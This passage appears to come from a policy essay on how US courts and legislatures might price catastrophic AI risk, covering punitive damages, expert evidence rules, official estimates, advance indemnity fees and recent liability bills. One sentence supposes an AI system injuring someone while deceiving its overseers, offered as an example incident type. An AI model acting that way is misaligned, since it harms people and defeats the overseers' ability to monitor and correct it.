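| Official minimum | A legislature or agency, though a jury may go higher | Proof that the minimum applies, and expert testimony for anything more | Courts test the minimum against the constitution and review any excess as usual |
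| No figure | A jury, from its general impression | The facts of the case | Judges, mainly by limiting the size of the award |

### Rival experts before a jury

A judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough data, and reliably applies a reliable method to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider factors such as whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether specialists generally accept it.

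Some parts of N would pass more easily than others. Evaluators can repeat one another's tests of what a system can do, and a large economics literature supports the value of a statistical life, at least for small risks. The weak part is the probability that a capable system would cause the disaster. Nobody knows how often estimates of that probability are wrong, and experts disagree enormously about it.

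The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. A developer would argue that the gap between a laboratory test and a $2 billion estimate of harm is too great. The plaintiff could reply that, under *Daubert*, shaky evidence should be challenged in cross-examination, not excluded. This reply has been weaker since the federal judiciary amended Rule 702 in 2023, when its advisory committee complained that many courts had let juries decide whether an expert had a sufficient basis, which is the judge's job. Many judges would probably admit the tests of what the system could do but exclude the final figure. State courts have their own rules, and some, including New York's, ask mainly whether specialists generally accept the method. An estimate of N would have trouble meeting that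 test too.

Judge Schlatter could safely admit almost all the expert evidence in Minnesota because she also made the findings and had months to write them. The SCC would also have a better chance than N of being admitted under Rule 702, since economists have reviewed its methods for years and drawn many of the damage estimates from data.

If the court admitted the evidence, the jury would hear about the particular system that failed, which no official table can describe in advance. The drawback is inconsistency. Brazilian courts have charged between $5 and $60 for a tonne of carbon dioxide, although each tonne does the same harm. Two juries considering the same AI system could differ by much more, and neither would have to follow the other.

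### An official estimate that courts presume correct

American law already has something like this for pollution. When an oil spill or toxic leak damages a river, government trustees can sue for the lost natural resources. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 and the 1980 Superfund law, courts presume that the trustees' estimate is right if they followed federal assessment rules, and the polluter has to show that it is wrong. Unlike the trustees, an agency estimating N would have no damage to inspect.

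The agency also could not publish N for every system in advance, because N depends on what each developer built and how carefully. It could publish the inputs that are the same for every defendant, such as the discount rate, the value of a life when millions of people die at once, and whether to count foreigners and future generations. In Minnesota, evidence could not settle choices like these, so the commissioners had to make them as policy decisions. A common set of inputs would prevent one jury from counting only American lives while another counts everyone's. The agency could add a range of probabilities for systems with particular abilities and safeguards, but it would rely on the same disputed expert opinions as a jury.

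A presumption would largely remove the plaintiff's problem with Rule 702, since no expert would have to prove the official method reliable. It would also make the uncertainty about N count against the developer instead of the plaintiff. The plaintiff would no longer have to prove N to a jury, and the developer would have to disprove the agency's number with evidence just as thin.

The agency's figure would therefore need closer scrutiny than the lenient review that the SCC passed in *Zero Zone*, because a presumption would require a company to pay a reasonable figure unless it could prove that figure wrong. Minnesota's procedure is a better model because the companies could cross-examine most of the witnesses before the commission adopted a price.

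Politics is the other danger, because presidents have often changed the federal carbon price. Courts could reduce the problem by using the AI figure in force when the company released its system, which fits Weil's rule that N should reflect what a reasonable developer would have estimated then. But if a president withdrew the figure, courts would have no figure to presume correct. A state legislature could guard against this by naming a specific edition in a statute, as Washington State did with the working group's 2016 carbon values, though that edition would go out of date.

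### An official minimum

An AI version of Brazil's minimum price, which is set per tonne, would need a different unit. The law could list types of incident, such as a system injuring someone while deceiving its overseers, and set a sum for each person injured.

US copyright law similarly lets a copyright owner who cannot prove a loss claim, in most cases, between $750 and $30,000 for each work copied, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. In 2012 the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld an award of $222,000 against a woman who had shared 24 songs online. It declined to apply the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages, partly because people could learn from the statute in advance what they might have to pay. A court might uphold a minimum in an AI statute for the same reason.

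The main risk is that the minimum would be far too low. In Weil's drug-trial example, a minimum of $1 million for each of the 100 participants would bring in $100 million, or 5 per cent of the jury's $2 billion valuation of the risk. Plaintiffs could try to prove more, but they would then face Rule 702 again, and many would probably accept the guaranteed minimum.

A fixed list would also reward companies only for preventing the listed incidents. Weil's own scheme carries a similar danger. When readers questioned him about *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he said his formula should give heavy weight to the elasticities for this reason. A flat sum per victim would lack that protection.

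### Leaving courts without a figure

Juries already set most punitive damages without a formula. The judge tells them to consider how badly the defendant behaved and how much it would take to deter others, and they choose an amount. A jury could treat the chance of catastrophe as making the company's behaviour worse without multiplying a probability by a loss, so nobody would have to defend an estimate of N.

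Without an accepted figure, a developer could not work out how much an extra precaution would save it in damages. Some courts would probably award nothing for the risk, as the federal court in Santarém did for climate damage when it found no accepted standard. Others would let the jury name a sum that includes the risk, so the jury would still be pricing it, but nobody could check the calculation.

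The case for having no figure is stronger if regulators are dealing with the risk. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper AI regulation arrives. Weil disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks developers impose on other people. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a student note in the *California Law Review*, suggests when each view is likely to be right. It compares lawsuits over rising seas with lawsuits over wildfires and concludes that litigation reduces catastrophic risk when no regulatory scheme covers the risk, the defendant created it, and the suit targets its underlying cause.

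A lawsuit can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. For example, the US Forest Service sets small fires to clear dead wood that would feed a large one. If it has to pay whenever a small fire escapes, it may set fewer, which would make large fires worse. Suits against AI developers mostly meet the note's conditions today. But developers also run the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. If a test hurt someone, a punitive award based on the catastrophe the test suggested was possible could discourage testing.

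### The limits on punitive damages

Under existing law, a jury could award N as punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, even if no one disputed the estimate. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil points out that courts could impose strict liability on AI developers alone by extending the doctrine that covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but they have no similar way to drop the malice or recklessness requirement only for AI. He therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow the punitive damages he wants.

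Recklessness generally means going ahead despite a known and serious risk. An official estimate could help to prove recklessness, since a company would struggle to deny knowing about a published figure. A company that had taken every precaution its regulator recommended would still have a good defence.

Weil also says that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on a risk that never came true. The closest is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO had used a worthless deed to claim oil and gas rights that it knew belonged to Alliance. Alliance's actual damages were $19,000, and the jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much, which the Court upheld. In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens compared the award with the millions of dollars in royalties that Alliance could have lost if the plan had worked. He also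 borrowed the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a pair of glasses. A jury may punish him for much more than the price of the glasses.

The gunman and the developer in Weil's drug trial were both lucky. But TXO intended to take the royalties, and Stevens was writing about harm likely to result from its conduct, whereas a catastrophe with a 0.2 per cent chance of happening is not likely in the ordinary sense.

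Later cases are less helpful to Weil. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between the punitive damages and the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), where a jury had awarded $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, the Court added that few awards with a ratio of ten to one or more will satisfy due process. It set no rigid limit and said higher ratios may be allowed where outrageous conduct causes only a small loss.

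*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a book chapter critical of the decision, traces the rule to the idea that people deserve fair notice of how severe a punishment may be. In the drug trial, the ratio would be 200 to one. At a ratio of nine to one, the 100 participants together would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of N.

The catastrophe's potential harm of $1 trillion is unlikely to justify the award under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). In that case, a smoker's widow had won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring "strangers to the litigation", partly because the defendant has no chance to contest those injuries. It also said that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. If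 the $1 trillion loss fell evenly on 340 million Americans, each participant's share would be about $2,900, which would barely change the ratio.

The result could be different for extinction, because the plaintiff would die too. If the plaintiff's own life is valued at $10 million, a $20 million award is only twice the potential harm. But if the court first multiplied that harm by a one-in-a-million probability, the potential harm would be $10, and the award would be two million times as large. The Supreme Court has not settled which method is right.

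Under *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*, jurors may still consider the danger to other people when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was. A law journal article on the case calls this distinction confusing and arguably contradictory. But it would allow a jury to treat a risk to millions as a reason for a larger award, while Weil's formula charges for that risk directly.

An official figure would therefore help most with Rule 702 and with fair notice. A legislature would have to remove the recklessness requirement and the caps that many states place on punitive damages. No statute can override the Due Process Clause, so the full award in Weil's example would probably need a new Supreme Court ruling. People exposed to the risk could not easily get around this limit by joining the suit, because the Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm that never materialised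 did not by itself entitle people to sue for damages in federal court.

A legislature could impose a different charge, such as a civil penalty that the state collects for releasing a dangerous system. The state would represent everyone the system endangered, much as Brazilian prosecutors sue over damage to the climate as a whole. The penalty would still have to satisfy the constitutional ban on excessive fines, but the rule about strangers to the litigation would be much less of an obstacle.

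### Trout's alternative: charge before the harm

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, rejects Weil's scheme and proposes a fee that developers pay before training a system. Besides the constitutional problem, he doubts that courts will find many small harms closely related to uninsurable ones. He expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc, to vary widely and to miss much of the available information. The awards would then be such a noisy signal that companies might consider it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety.

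Weil replies that rough estimates are tolerable if juries are unbiased. That holds only if companies can afford the larger awards and the average award is right at each level of care. Suppose a careful developer creates $1 billion of expected harm and a careless one creates $4 billion. If juries made each pay $2.5 billion, the awards would be correct on average but would give neither developer a reason to be careful.

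Judicial review would add a downward bias, because judges can reduce an excessive punitive award, but federal judges cannot raise one that is too low. If juries were equally likely to award $10 million or $30 million, and judges cut anything above $25 million to that amount, the average would fall from $20 million to $17.5 million. Trout's objection is therefore stronger than the reply allows, although it depends on how much jury awards would vary, which nobody knows.

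Under Trout's scheme, every developer above a certain level of computing power would have to buy an indemnity from the government for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each one is in a regular survey. With the numbers from Weil's drug trial, the fee would be $2 billion.

The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

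information score = log (actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

If 30 per cent of experts put a risk above 1 per cent, and the experts had predicted that 20 per cent would, that answer scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. The opposite answer, given by 70 per cent when 80 per cent was predicted, scores about −0.13. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so an expert who believes that most of the others are being honest does best by being honest too. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, fining collusion, and making sure that the great majority of those surveyed are independent experts.

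An advance fee has two advantages over damages. It does not depend on a small failure happening first, whereas Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that his own scheme would not work for risks that produce no such failures. The fee also works when the sum is more than the company can pay, because a company that cannot afford an $82 billion fee does not train the system. An award of that size would bankrupt the company only after it had released the system.

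The estimate is no easier to make, however. Honest experts can all be wrong, and the result would depend on which experts the government invited. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. A new administration may also be able to change the panel or the assumed cost of a disaster as easily as earlier ones changed the discount rate in the social cost of carbon.

Trout also recommends tying the fee to computing power, adjusted for software efficiency. He criticises the American nuclear indemnity scheme because it charged power stations by their maximum output, which gave operators no reason to be more careful after building them. His own fee would have the same fault unless the survey distinguished careful developers from careless ones with equally large systems. He mentions individual fees but does not explain how experts outside a company would know enough to set them.

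The Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. The scheme has made a modest profit, but this is weak evidence that the fees were high enough, because no American accident has come near the upper layers. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers in such a system to act partly as regulators, by studying the risks and encouraging safer design, but not to replace regulation.

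The government may end up insuring AI developers even if it doesn't charge them for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that "charity hazard", the tendency to take more risk when one expects a rescue, could arise if the government came to see AI companies as too important to fail. Trout's fee would at least make the companies pay for that protection. For extinction, the fee would be a tax on risk rather than a payment for insurance, because no government would survive to pay the indemnity.

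### Who should receive the money

Weil's formula would award 100 trial participants very large sums for a danger to everyone else. The law professor Catherine Sharkey proposed a way to deal with such windfalls in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003). She argued that some punitive damages in effect compensate for harm to people who are not in court, and that courts should treat that part as a separate category, "societal damages". The money could go to other victims or, where the harm is too diffuse, to a public fund.

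Some American law already diverts part of a punitive award away from the plaintiff. Georgia takes 75 per cent of punitive damages in product liability cases, after deducting a share of the legal costs. In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court approved $30 million in punitive damages against a health insurer that had mistreated a cancer patient, and directed much of it to a cancer research fund. Under Georgia's rule, each participant in the drug trial would keep about $5 million of the $20 million. That is 50 times the loss, and enough to make an expensive lawsuit worthwhile. But both sides would have a strong incentive to settle before the verdict, because the state takes a share only of a judgment.

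Sharkey's idea fits AI risk imperfectly because her societal damages compensate people the defendant has already hurt, and a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims. She also wrote four years before *Philip Morris*, so a court might now reject damages for people outside the case, whatever they are called. Paying the damages into a fund still seems better than giving them to the plaintiffs, because the fund could spend the money on reducing the risk.

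The money could fund AI safety research. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* that lawsuits do little to encourage this research, since competitors can use the results for free, and he suggests prizes or subsidies. Trout would spend his proposed fees on it through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government tops up each project's funding to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Four contributions of $25 million would give a project (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or $400 million, in total, while a single contribution of $100 million would get no top-up. The formula favors projects with many contributors because wide support suggests that the research is useful to the whole industry. Companies could exploit it by funding one another's projects, so this scheme would also need rules against collusion.

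### What current bills say about damages

The liability bills of 2025 and 2026 mainly concern harm that has already happened. The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would make developers strictly liable for harm from defective AI systems. Plaintiffs would have to prove their claims by a preponderance of the evidence and could recover "damages, restitution, or other compensation". The enforcement section does not mention punitive damages, but the bill allows stronger state protections, so states might be able to add punitive damages themselves.

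The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) sounds closer to Weil's proposal, but it imposes liability only after a catastrophe happens. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote it as a model for state legislatures. The act would declare the development of the most powerful AI models an abnormally dangerous activity and impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. The drug trial, with 100 people ill, would fall below that threshold. If a disaster caused more damage than the company could pay for, the damages would still go largely unpaid.

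The model bill leaves other state law in place, so a plaintiff could still seek punitive damages for a near miss. But it caps most civil penalties at $5 million per violation. Under *Gore*, judges compare punitive damages with civil penalties for similar conduct, so a developer could cite the cap against a $2 billion award. A legislature that wanted Weil's scheme would have to set civil penalties on the scale of the punitive awards.

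Other proposals differ in how easily they would let people sue. The RISE Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would protect developers from liability for errors when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers disclose enough about those products. The protection would not cover recklessness, the usual ground for punitive damages. The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Fulcrum contrasts the draft with a federal policy framework that opposed open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible when other people misuse their tools.

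By October 2026 the Trump administration was more favourable to lawsuits. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred existing liability law to new rules, although few precedents show whether the developer or the user should pay. That month Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents (Targeted News Service; Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee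 released a separate plan for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

No federal agency appears to have a duty to price AI catastrophe. The nearest thing is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to humanity, including those from new technology, and to estimate likelihood and consequences separately where credible estimates were possible. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment and published it in 2024, with a chapter on AI. Like the expert surveys, such an assessment covers the risk from AI as a whole, not the risk from one company's decision.

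The Commerce Department could plausibly produce a more specific estimate. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes another draft, the Great American AI Act, which would make large developers publish plans for catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report safety incidents. The draft would also let the commerce secretary set minimum quality standards. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have separately discussed letting the secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Incident reports would give an agency a count of small failures, which Weil's formula needs in addition to N, but not the number of small failures to expect for each catastrophe.
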